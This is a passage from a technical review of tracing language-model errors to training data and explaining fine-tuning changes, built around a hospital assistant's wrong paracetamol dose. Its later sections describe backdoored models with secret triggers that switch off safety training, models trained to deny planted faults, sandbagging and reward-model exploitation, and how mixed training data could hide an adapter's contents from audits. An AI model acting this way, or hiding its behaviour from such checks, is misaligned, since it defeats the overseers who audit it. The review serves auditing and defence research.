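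Chang and colleagues had found that TrackStar clearly beat word search on a similar test. Berdoz and colleagues may have reached a different result because they attributed whole generated sentences instead of short factual answers, left out part of TrackStar, and counted both falls and rises in probability as successes. Their score also resembles how their own method works. They confirmed their result by retraining, but only for four sentences and a very small model.

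An investigator who tries several methods will therefore probably get a different list of suspect training examples from each. Someone who wanted to clear a particular supplier of training data could choose the method that ranked that supplier's examples lowest, a risk that Schoenegger and Roth also mention.

### Deleting the suspects or rewriting them

The most direct check is to retrain without the top-ranked examples, and the results for ordinary fine-tuning are poor. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained a LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that appeared afterwards. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained. In most cases this had no more effect than removing random examples, whether EK-FAC or another method ranked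 them. For instance, only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were "valid" or something similar, but the model still said so after the top 10% were removed.

The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which did become less common. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model had already learned most of the other behaviours as part of acting like an assistant, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. When they trained an adapter on only coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. If they are right, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible for those behaviours, even though every method still ranks the examples.

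They also planted a known cause by training a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary examples. The model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it only slightly further, to 12.2%, although 71% of them were risky advice. A language model that read the examples found 97% of the risky advice, and removing the examples it picked eliminated the behaviour. Reading works when the bad advice is recognisable, so it would not work for the lists of numbers in subliminal learning.

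Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* whether the fault lies with the choice of examples or with deleting them. They used EK-FAC to find the examples that most strengthened or weakened a model's tendency to decline questions it can't answer. They then retrained four models after deleting these examples, counting them twice, or rewriting their responses. Deleting and double-counting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses changed the behaviour as intended, and more than rewriting random examples did.

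The researchers repeated the experiment with the refusal of harmful requests. The table shows scores on one safety test, where the unchanged model scored 0.841 and higher is safer:

| Change to the examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
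| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting the first group twice made the model less safe, and counting the second group twice made it safer, which is the opposite of what would have happened if the scores had been right. These differences are small and may be chance. Rewriting the responses so that they complied had a large effect, especially in the first group.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples that do affect a behaviour, even though deleting them doesn't show it. This finding is useful to someone who wants to change a model, although rewriting the first group to refuse also halved the score on a test of whether the model answers harmless requests. The finding is weaker evidence about the cause of an existing behaviour, because rewriting an example introduces a new cause. To find out whether the original example caused the wrong dose, the hospital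 needs the result of deleting it. On another safety test, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as much as rewriting the chosen ones, which lowered it to 0.334.

### Where the scores are useful

Bae and colleagues explain why influence scores can disagree with retraining and still be informative, and they list finding mislabelled examples among the suitable uses. An example with a wrong label tends to conflict with the rest of the data, so it can stand out even if the predicted size of its effect is wrong. The hospital's exam question with the wrong option marked as correct might stand out in this way. A person can check suspected examples by reading them, so a ranking that puts the faulty question in the top 50 of 5,000 saves a lot of work even if the other 49 are harmless.

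The scores are also more promising when fine-tuning taught the model something new through a limited set of examples, as with the invented facts. The hospital can check whether the dose was new to the model by asking the base model about it without the adapter. If the base model already gives 8,000 milligrams, the adapter's training examples are unlikely to be the source of the error, whatever their scores.

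If the base model gives the right dose, the hospital could rank the examples using the gradient of the log-odds between the two doses. It should then retrain the adapter without the top-ranked group, and several more times without random groups of the same size. The random groups are essential for judging whether the ranking worked better than chance. In the test with financial advice, removing the examples EK-FAC chose cut the misaligned answers by about a third, but removing random examples cut them by a quarter.

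## Does attribution improve when it uses the model's activations?

Using activations improves attribution for some errors. Methods that compare activations have beaten influence functions at finding planted examples, often with much less computation. Researchers also used one to trace a real safety fault to part of an ordinary training set. But these methods have not helped find the sources of an assistant's general habits, such as telling users their feelings are valid. Removing the examples they picked mostly changed such habits no more than removing random examples did.

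### From weights to activations

Gradients take a lot of space to store, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* gives two more reasons to use something else. The effect of one example is spread thinly over all the trained weights, where noise can hide it, and a person can't interpret a change to a single weight. Short responses also tend to have larger gradients, so a method that multiplies gradients together may rank an example highly just because it is short.

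Activations are smaller than the weights, with a few thousand numbers per token at each layer, and some activation directions match recognisable properties, such as the toxic character in GPT-4o. Activation methods therefore estimate how a training example would change what the model computes, rather than its weights.

The paper's own method, RepT (representation gradient tracing), builds a short signature for each training example:

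1. It picks a layer by finding where the activations differ most from those of the layer before. If no layer stands out, it takes the last one.
2. It records the activation h at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request.
3. It records the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. This shows how the activation would have to change to make the response more likely.
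4. It joins the two lists into one.

RepT builds the same signature for the faulty answer, which for the hospital would be the nurse's question followed by "8,000". The score of a training example z for a faulty answer q is the cosine similarity of their signatures:

$$s(z) = [\,h(z),\ g(z)\,], \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \cos\bigl(s(z),\, s(q)\bigr)$$

The researchers tested RepT on LoRA adapters with planted causes. One training set mixed 4,750 ordinary examples with 250 in which the assistant went along with a harmful request. In another, 5% of 5,000 prompts began with the trigger "TY", which went with a changed tone in the response. In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples gave the symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag. The table shows what share of each method's top ten examples were planted ones, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

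| Method | Harmful answers | Trigger | Wrong symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Influence functions | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.759 |
| DataInf | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.678 |
| LESS | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.363 |
| RepT | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

The 0.001 for influence functions is far worse than chance, so something must have made them rank the harmful examples low. The length of the responses is probably the cause, since another gradient method, TracIn, rose from 0.035 to 0.635 once the researchers normalised its gradients. Influence functions also did twice as well as LESS on the wrong symbol, so the 0.001 is weak evidence of how they perform in general. Results for the rival methods also vary within the paper, which reports LESS's precision in the top hundred as 0.425 in one comparison and 0.851 in another, apparently for the same model and task.

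RepT's results hardly vary. It also stays accurate further down its ranking, which matters to a hospital that wants to remove every bad example. Of the 250 examples it ranked highest for harmful answers, 98.8% were planted, compared with 24% for LESS. RepT took 22 minutes, while influence functions took 20 hours.

### Why planted examples are easy to find

In the first test, the planted examples and the test questions were all harmful requests. An activation that summarises the request would group them together whether or not the planted examples caused the model's answers. In the trigger test, all the planted and test prompts began with the same two letters. The planted examples clearly caused the behaviour here, because adapters trained without them almost never showed it. But attribution with RepT would be much harder if bad car advice had made the hospital's assistant careless with doses,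 since a question about brakes has little in common with a question about paracetamol.

Planted behaviours can also leave unusual traces in the activations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks and found such traces in models trained on synthetic documents. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) replanted one quirk using training data made by a different procedure, and the quirk became harder to read from the activations in every version. Neither study tested attribution to training examples, but a method that reads activations may succeed partly because of how the experimenters planted the cause.

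### Remove, retrain and compare

Retraining without the top-ranked examples and comparing the result with retraining after random deletions tests attribution better than counting planted examples does. Because training runs vary, Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs for each experiment, combining four random starting points with three data orders.

Their results show that finding bad examples is different from finding influential ones. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads the text. Given one good and one bad example, WildGuard scored the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC did so 91.7% of the time. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. When all the career advice was bad, removing the fifth that WildGuard judged most harmful made no significant difference,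 but removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked most influential did.

Paulo and colleagues also ranked the bad advice by influence, split it into tenths, and trained a model on each tenth. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The influence scores worked best on the model that produced them, so a hospital would probably do better with a ranking made using its own model than with one made using someone else's.

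The activation methods that Rosser and Lee tried did well on their half-and-half mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary examples. One method measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations for each training example, and compared this with the shift for questions that brought out the bad behaviour. Another used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to separate answers with the behaviour from answers without it. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove:

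| Method of choosing | Risky advice among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 97% | 0.0% |

The activation-shift method removed slightly fewer of the planted risky-advice examples than EK-FAC did, but it left half as many misaligned answers. Ranking the two methods by the number of planted examples removed would have wrongly put EK-FAC first.

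### A trait in place of an answer

An influence function starts from a single answer, which contains much besides the fault. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that told a user to take violent revenge and added remarks about identity checks and privacy. Influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

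Their remedy is to replace the loss on the answer with a direction v in the activations that stands for a trait, such as malice. One common way to find v is to average the activations over many malicious answers and subtract the average over ordinary ones. If a(x) is the activation for text x, the strength of the trait is

$$f_v(x) = v^{\top}a(x)$$

Training on an example z moves the weights roughly along −H⁻¹∇L(z), so its influence on the trait, when the model processes the text q, is

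$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A high value means that z strengthens the trait. (Kowal and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign.) Tracing the revenge answer with this score turned up training examples about conspiracy theories, crime and slavery.

The calculation still needs gradients and curvature, but Kowal and colleagues show that two simpler methods are approximations of it. Let J(x) contain the derivatives of the activation for x with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the trait is J(q)ᵀv, and the gradient of the loss is J(z)ᵀ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activation. Ignoring curvature, by setting H to the identity matrix, gives

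$$I_v(z) \approx -v^{\top}J(q)J(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

The product J(q)J(z)ᵀ describes how far a lesson learned from z carries over to q. Replacing it with the identity matrix as well leaves −vᵀ∇ₐL(z). The negative gradient here is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training response y more likely. The difference between the activations for y and for the model's own response y′ to the same prompt x can stand in for it:

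$$I_v(z) \approx v^{\top}\bigl[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\bigr]$$

This is the projection difference. The vector filter, vᵀa(x, y), leaves out the model's own response and needs only one pass through the model for each example.

The last step can lead to the wrong ranking. Suppose v represents carelessness with doses. One discharge letter scores 0.9, but the base model's own letter for that patient would have scored 0.8, so the model has little new to learn from it. Another letter scores 0.5, where the base model's would have scored 0. The vector filter ranks the first letter higher. The projection difference is 0.1 for the first letter and 0.5 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second higher.

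Removing J(q)J(z)ᵀ is more worrying, because it assumes that whatever the model learns from a letter carries over fully to the nurse's question, when the investigator is trying to find out whether it does.

For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142, influence functions 1,161 and Concept Influence 1,170. The 20-fold speedup in the paper therefore applies to the vector filter, while Concept Influence was no faster than influence functions.

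Kowal and colleagues tested the methods by retraining on four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad. The bad examples were extreme opinions in one dataset, and dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems in the others. On all four, filtering by Concept Influence changed the traits more reliably than filtering by influence functions. The methods that need less compute did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. For sycophancy in a Qwen model, the projection difference performed best on those two datasets. But with the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model malicious. The vector filter is therefore least reliable when the training examples don't resemble the error they cause, which is when an investigator most needs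 help.

They also used a collection of real conversations between volunteers, of which 2 to 3% were toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss on a test of conversational ability. This result is useful for choosing data, but a difference of 1.5 points out of 100 is weak evidence about causes.

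### A fault that nobody planted

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, comes closer to a real investigation in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Its researchers Xiao and Aranguri examined a fault in OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The fault arose in ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to make the accepted one more likely than the rejected one.

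After this training, the model obeyed some harmful requests if they included an instruction about format. When a user asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, the model complied 95% of the time, whereas before the training it had refused every time. Without the word limit, it refused both before and after the training.

Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that showed the fault. For each, they subtracted the activation for the earlier version's answer from the activation for the later version's, and averaged the differences into one vector, b. For each training pair, they subtracted the activation for the rejected answer from the one for the accepted answer. They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

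$$\text{score} = \cos\bigl(b,\ a(x, y_{\text{accepted}}) - a(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr)$$

All the activations came from the earlier version. The formula resembles the projection difference but uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused it.

To check the vector itself, they added it to the earlier version's activations. The model became much more willing to obey harmful requests with a format instruction, but hardly changed on those without one. They then altered the training data, repeated the preference training and tested the result on 120 prompts from real conversations:

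| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The first figure is the best evidence about the cause, because it comes only from removing examples. Swapping the labels also adds 30,000 new examples that teach the model to refuse, so the 78% reflects both removing an old cause and adding a new one. The swap also slightly lowered the model's mathematics score. The 84% isn't directly comparable either, because that change probably removed far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, more than a third of the pairs would have involved one of the four. But the 84% result suggests a practical shortcut for the hospital, which could record who or what wrote each letter and test whole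 sources.

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by LESS, or by a language model that judged how toxic the answers were, had less effect. But both did better than the activation method when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which LESS also used. Xiao and Aranguri found them by running 8,000 candidates 400 times each, which produced 3.2 million answers.

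The hospital could use the same idea on its discharge letters. The vector b would be the activation for "8,000" minus the activation for "4,000", averaged over many wordings of the nurse's question. The discharge letters have no rejected versions, so letters written by the base model would have to replace them. The closest published test of a single wrong fact is in RepT, which used a planted error, the wrong symbol for silver.

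### Looking for the trigger in the text

Some failures have a cause that can be read in the training data, but nobody noticed it because it lies in how several datasets combine. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) present TURF, a tool that looks for such causes without using activations or gradients. They tested it on Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers have released all 940,000 of its fine-tuning examples.

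Before any investigation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". TURF sorts the descriptions of prompts into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. Given a bad answer, it then works as follows:

1. It describes the bad answer and picks out the descriptions most responsible for the fault.
2. It finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that match these most closely.
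3. It counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among the matching examples.
4. It names as the trigger the feature of the user's prompt whose group has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a user had asked a question in elaborate language. For this error, 831 of TURF's 1,000 matches had prompts with elaborate, formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single dataset of coding problems. Tülu 3 also claimed that its developer, Ai2, had made other companies' models. For that error, only 212 matches were prompts about the model's identity, but the whole collection contained just 220 such prompts.

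A high count doesn't prove that a feature caused the error, and it can mislead if the feature is common throughout the data. Murray and colleagues therefore retrained models to test the cause of another failure. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because about 250 training examples corrected false claims of the same form, such as the question of when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Removing those examples made the model deny fewer true facts, as did adding examples that confirmed true facts. They repeated only the supervised fine-tuning, although the full model had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

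Changing the prompt is also a quick way to test TURF's attributions without retraining. Murray and colleagues added mathematical typesetting commands to ordinary arithmetic problems, because these commands were common in a training set whose answers used a particular software tool. Tülu 3 then tried to use that tool, which it didn't have, 50% more often. If TURF attributed the wrong dose to the phrase "maximum daily", the hospital could ask the question again without that phrase.

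### Habits that survive filtering

Like EK-FAC, probes and activation shifts mostly did no better than random removal on the seven assistant habits that Rosser and Lee studied. A probe's apparent success with one habit, the use of ethical frameworks, came from a training run that had gone badly, in which the model behaved like the base model on every other habit too.

They then tried to remove the most visible habit, the use of bold type, by deleting every bold marker from the training data. The retrained model still used bold type in just as many of its answers.

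Further tests support Rosser and Lee's explanation that fine-tuning mostly brings out habits the base model had already learned. Starting the base model's reasoning with the word "Okay" moved it towards the fine-tuned model on most of the habits and closed the gap entirely on some. They also repeated two of the filtering experiments on an earlier version of the base model, which was trained on less assistant-like text. Filtering worked somewhat better there, as their explanation predicts. But they can't rule out that every example teaches the habits a little, as the number lists do in subliminal learning.

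The exception was refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning only on coding problems didn't produce refusals, and the word "Okay" didn't bring them out. Refusals returned when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned on the coding problems plus the quarter of the examples that their methods had linked to refusal. Removing a suspected cause and then restoring it gives stronger evidence than removing it alone.

That exception makes the conflict with Goodfire's result much smaller, since the OLMo 2 fault was also a change in when a model refuses. In both studies, the behaviour depended on a limited set of examples, and the base model would not have shown it without them. The same was true of the planted financial advice. Filtering fails when the base model already shows the behaviour, or when the remaining examples are enough to teach it.

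The data and the tests also differ. A preference pair contains both the behaviour and its opposite, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what the two answers share. Rosser and Lee had only single responses. They also trained a reduced version of the assistant, using a LoRA adapter and 1% of the full data. It gave a usable answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for the published model, so some of its habits may have been too weak or too variable to measure well. But that doesn't easily explain why bold type persisted after every bold marker was removed.

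Before it ranks anything, the hospital can check the base model more strictly by supplying the first words of an answer along with the nurse's question. It can also train an adapter on letters unrelated to drugs. If the wrong dose appears in either case, filtering the letters is unlikely to remove it.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking always puts some example first, even when no example in the list caused the error. In the OLMo 2 data, the highest-ranked pairs rewarded the model for complying, while the lowest-ranked pairs rewarded it for refusing very similar requests. The scores identify both groups but don't show why the first affected the model more than the second.

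Suppose 1,000 pairs push a model towards compliance with a strength of 0.5 and another 1,000 push it away with the same strength. The average push is zero, so the dataset might not change the model at all. A ranking would still identify 1,000 pairs as likely causes of compliance. On this view, an investigator should try to predict how the whole dataset will change the model rather than rank single examples.

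Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predicted what a model would learn from preference data before training it. They passed the preference pairs through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each answer. Their candidates were the features that were clearly more common in accepted answers than in rejected ones. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which summarises the work, the predictions matched the changes after training with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. The figure comes from Goodfire's own tests, and Goodfire sells a product based on the method.

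The method revealed faults that nobody had thought to test for. In Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo models, it found groups of pairs that taught models to invent web links and to praise nonsensical ideas about physics. Changing the data or the training only partly reduced these two faults. The method also linked the models' greater willingness to answer harmful requests to pairs that presented such requests as fiction. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, says this traces part of the loss of safety, and that the work depended on having the individual pairs and the intermediate versions of the model. A hospital that keeps its letters and a copy of its base model has the equivalent for its own adapter, but not for what the base model learned earlier.

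An average can also miss a cause. The passage about vermilion changed a model's answers, but a single text would hardly have moved the average of a large dataset. If the hospital's assistant gets only the paracetamol dose wrong, ranking individual letters is the better place to start. The hospital will learn more from the letters' combined effect if the assistant has started making mistakes with doses in general.

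## Can a weight change be explained without its training data?

An investigator who has copies of the model from before and after a weight change can often work out broadly what the change was about without the training data. The details are much harder to recover, as is the condition that triggers a hidden behaviour. Even a correct account of the change doesn't show that it caused a particular wrong answer.

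Suppose the hospital downloaded its plain-language adapter from another company, which won't release the training data. The hospital can still switch the adapter off and see whether the wrong dose disappears. If the adapter caused the error, the hospital will also want to know what else the adapter may get wrong. Without training examples to read, it can only compare the model with and without the adapter, which researchers call model diffing.

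### What unrelated text gives away

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Their method has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts. Record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
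2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the texts. This gives a vector δ for each position.
3. Insert δ into a prompt made of repeated words and list the words that the model then finds most likely.
4. Add an enlarged copy of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and look for a common theme in the answers.

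One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning from lists of numbers. For this model, the third step produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fourth step, the response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist also mentioned cats.

The researchers tested 33 models with planted behaviours, most of which had learned false facts from invented documents. An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and the altered answers, asked both models up to five questions, and then described the fine-tuning. It got the broad purpose right for 91% of the models. An agent without the word lists and altered answers was right for 39%, even with 50 questions.

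The agent did less well on details. Another language model graded its descriptions from 1 to 5, and the descriptions of only 30% of the models got a 4 or better. For a model with false beliefs about baking, naming the subject earned a 2, and higher grades required particular facts, such as an oven temperature. The hospital would therefore be more likely to learn that the adapter concerns medicines than that it gives 8,000 milligrams for paracetamol.

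Minder and colleagues also warn that their test models are unusually easy to read. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever the text in front of it. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the base model's value:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

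The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that points along δ. After the replacement, all three models tested predicted their fine-tuning texts less well. Two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the constant signal is a form of overfitting.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the signal. When the researchers mixed web text into 40,000 fine-tuning texts, even 4,000 web texts clearly weakened it, and with 40,000 no agent scored above 2 on average. The models also learned the false facts less well, although the drop was large in only one of the three. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace.

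A company that trained its adapter on a mixture of medical and everyday writing may therefore have accidentally hidden the adapter's contents, and an attacker could hide them on purpose. If the hospital finds nothing with this method, that is not evidence that the adapter is harmless.

### Asking the model what it learned

A more direct approach is to ask the changed model what it has learned. Models usually answer this badly, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an extra adapter to improve the answers. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first made thousands of small adapters whose contents they knew. They then loaded these one at a time alongside the extra adapter A, and trained only A, to minimise

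$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(\text{model } M + \Delta_i + A;\ \text{question } q_i,\ \text{answer } y_i\bigr)$$

M is the base model, Δᵢ is the change made by small adapter i, and yᵢ is a true description of that change. After training, an investigator can load A together with an unfamiliar adapter and ask the same question. (EditScope likewise trains a model to decode a change to its own weights, but only to name the answer inserted by an edit.)

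In the main test, each small adapter made the model bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. The researchers trained A on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on another 100. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when the same question was asked without A. In a second test, each small adapter was trained on 100 news stories that shared a headline, and a different A scored 4.22 at recovering the headline.

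But each version of A worked only on the kind of adapter used to train it. The one for hidden topics scored 1.25 on news, and the one for news scored 1.22 on hidden topics, hardly better than no help. Goel and colleagues also trained A to name the secret code instead of the topic. It got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that naming the code may be much harder because it requires the model to run a detector backwards, while naming the topic only requires it to start the behaviour. They admit this is partly speculation.

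In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used more varied training to make the method work on unfamiliar behaviours. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with behaviours ranging from harmless quirks to playing down fire risks. They then trained it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

They tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted faults that were also trained to deny them. An agent with access to the adapter identified the fault 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success. The adapter itself correctly described the fault at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but a hospital that didn't already know the fault couldn't tell which description to believe.

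The reports also tended to leave out what the hospital would most need to know. Nine other test models complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. With five guesses per model, the method identified the harmful compliance at least once in seven of the nine, but no guess mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. With the introspection adapter, its reports described 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but they never described the habits' shared purpose, which was to raise its score.

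Invented reports are a bigger problem. When a model has none of the behaviours that the introspection adapter was built to describe, the adapter tends to report one anyway. Two models from the UK AI Security Institute deliberately performed below their ability (sandbagging). With the adapter loaded, 33% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from comparable models that didn't sandbag.

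A short calculation shows how little one such answer proves. Suppose that one suspicious model in ten really sandbags. The chance that it does so, given one answer that claims it, is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.33}{0.1 \times 0.33 + 0.9 \times 0.158} = 0.19$$

The report has raised the probability from 10% to 19%, which justifies a test but not a conclusion.

### Self-reports that need the training data

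Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that introspection adapters can also fail without warning. They tested eight fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. The adapter described some behaviours in response to every prompt and others in response to none. For a model that slipped French phrases into its answers, the adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10% when they changed only the LoRA settings used to create the model. A hospital that uses another company's model has no control over those settings.

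Their alternative, SAR, trains a separate reporting adapter for each model under investigation. SAR averages the model's activations on up to 500 of its training prompts and subtracts the average on neutral prompts. The difference is a direction that represents the learned behaviour. The reporting adapter then learns to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. The training objective also discourages the model from acting out the behaviour, for example by answering in French, instead of describing it.

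| Result over all eight models | Introspection adapter | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one correct description in five answers | 39% | 66% |
| Answers that describe an invented behaviour | 59% | 29% |

SAR needs the training data, so it can't help with the downloaded adapter. Investigators can use it to find out what a model learned from data they can already read. The hospital could use it on its own discharge letters, because harmless or narrow examples can teach a model something much broader.

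Some evidence suggests that SAR does more than paraphrase the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to five stages of one training run, in which a model learned to switch to French after a secret token. The training data were the same throughout, but at most 8% of prompts produced a correct report before the model had properly learned the behaviour, and over half did afterwards. They also tested a model trained only on false answers to trivia questions. A language model judged that 420 of SAR's 500 answers described a general habit of saying false things. That number is probably too high, because independent raters accepted only about 30% of such judgements across the experiments.

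SAR doesn't reveal triggers either. Both kinds of adapter sometimes described the behaviour correctly but gave a false trigger for it, such as a greeting in Spanish. A false trigger could be worse for the hospital than none, because the hospital might test the wrong questions and then trust the adapter.

### Patterns in the weight difference

The adapter's own weights can also give some information. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's and apply singular value decomposition to the difference. They keep the 20 largest components from each of two matrices in every layer. The output directions of these components often correspond to newly learned behaviours.

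Their program, WeightWatch, then monitors the model in use. For every token, it measures how closely the activation aligns with each direction, and it flags a text if any measurement falls outside the range seen so far. On models with a secret trigger that switched off their safety training, it flagged 93 to 100% of the prompts containing the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. Its results were less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, where it flagged 36 to 95% of questions about that subject.

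An ordinary text causes a false alarm when it sets a new maximum or minimum along any direction. Among 1,000 similar texts, the latest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions and n texts, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 ordinary texts. The actual rate may fall below 1% much sooner.

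Unlike the methods that describe the whole change, WeightWatch gives a result for a single question. If the nurse's question sets off the alarm, the adapter's strongest changes respond to it unusually. That is a reason for suspicion, but the response may have nothing to do with the number in the answer. And if the adapter gives wrong doses all day, the alarm may sound only once, because the program widens its range after each alarm. To test for a cause, the investigator can remove the suspicious direction u from the activation a and let the model continue:

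$$a_{\text{new}} = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

If the dose becomes correct, and removing other directions doesn't have the same effect, that part of the change helped to cause the error.

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied WeightWatch to well-known public assistants, where no experimenter had planted anything to find, and found signs of training on emoji use, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked some of these findings against the public training data for OLMo. These results make the method more promising for real adapters than success on planted triggers alone would.

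In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026), an independent researcher, tried to identify the kind of training from the weight difference alone, without running the model. Paul made 38 adapters for one 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Some came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, and others from preference training that rewarded either harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier using the size, shape and direction of the components from the singular value decomposition separated all the groups without error.

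The test sets had only two to five adapters per group, which weakens this result. The healthy adapters were also trained with a different method from the two bad groups, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the method instead of the harm. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful preference training avoids the second problem, but Paul tested it on only five adapters.

The classifier failed completely on adapters that Paul built from steering vectors without training, rating every one healthier than every adapter from preference training. The steering-vector adapters made the model produce gibberish, so this result is weak evidence of how the classifier would rate a working adapter from an unfamiliar source. But it does show that a good score can be meaningless if the company used a method the classifier wasn't trained on.

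Paul also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the classifier's score and how often 24 of the models obeyed harmful requests. Most of this correlation came from the gap between the healthy group and the rest, so we can learn little from the score about which of two bad adapters is more dangerous, and nothing about doses.

### Finding where a new fact acts

The interpretability researcher in the hospital's investigation wants to know which part of the model carried the wrong figure. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, developed a method for this that needs only the two models and a question. As the model reads the question, the researchers choose which weights process each token:

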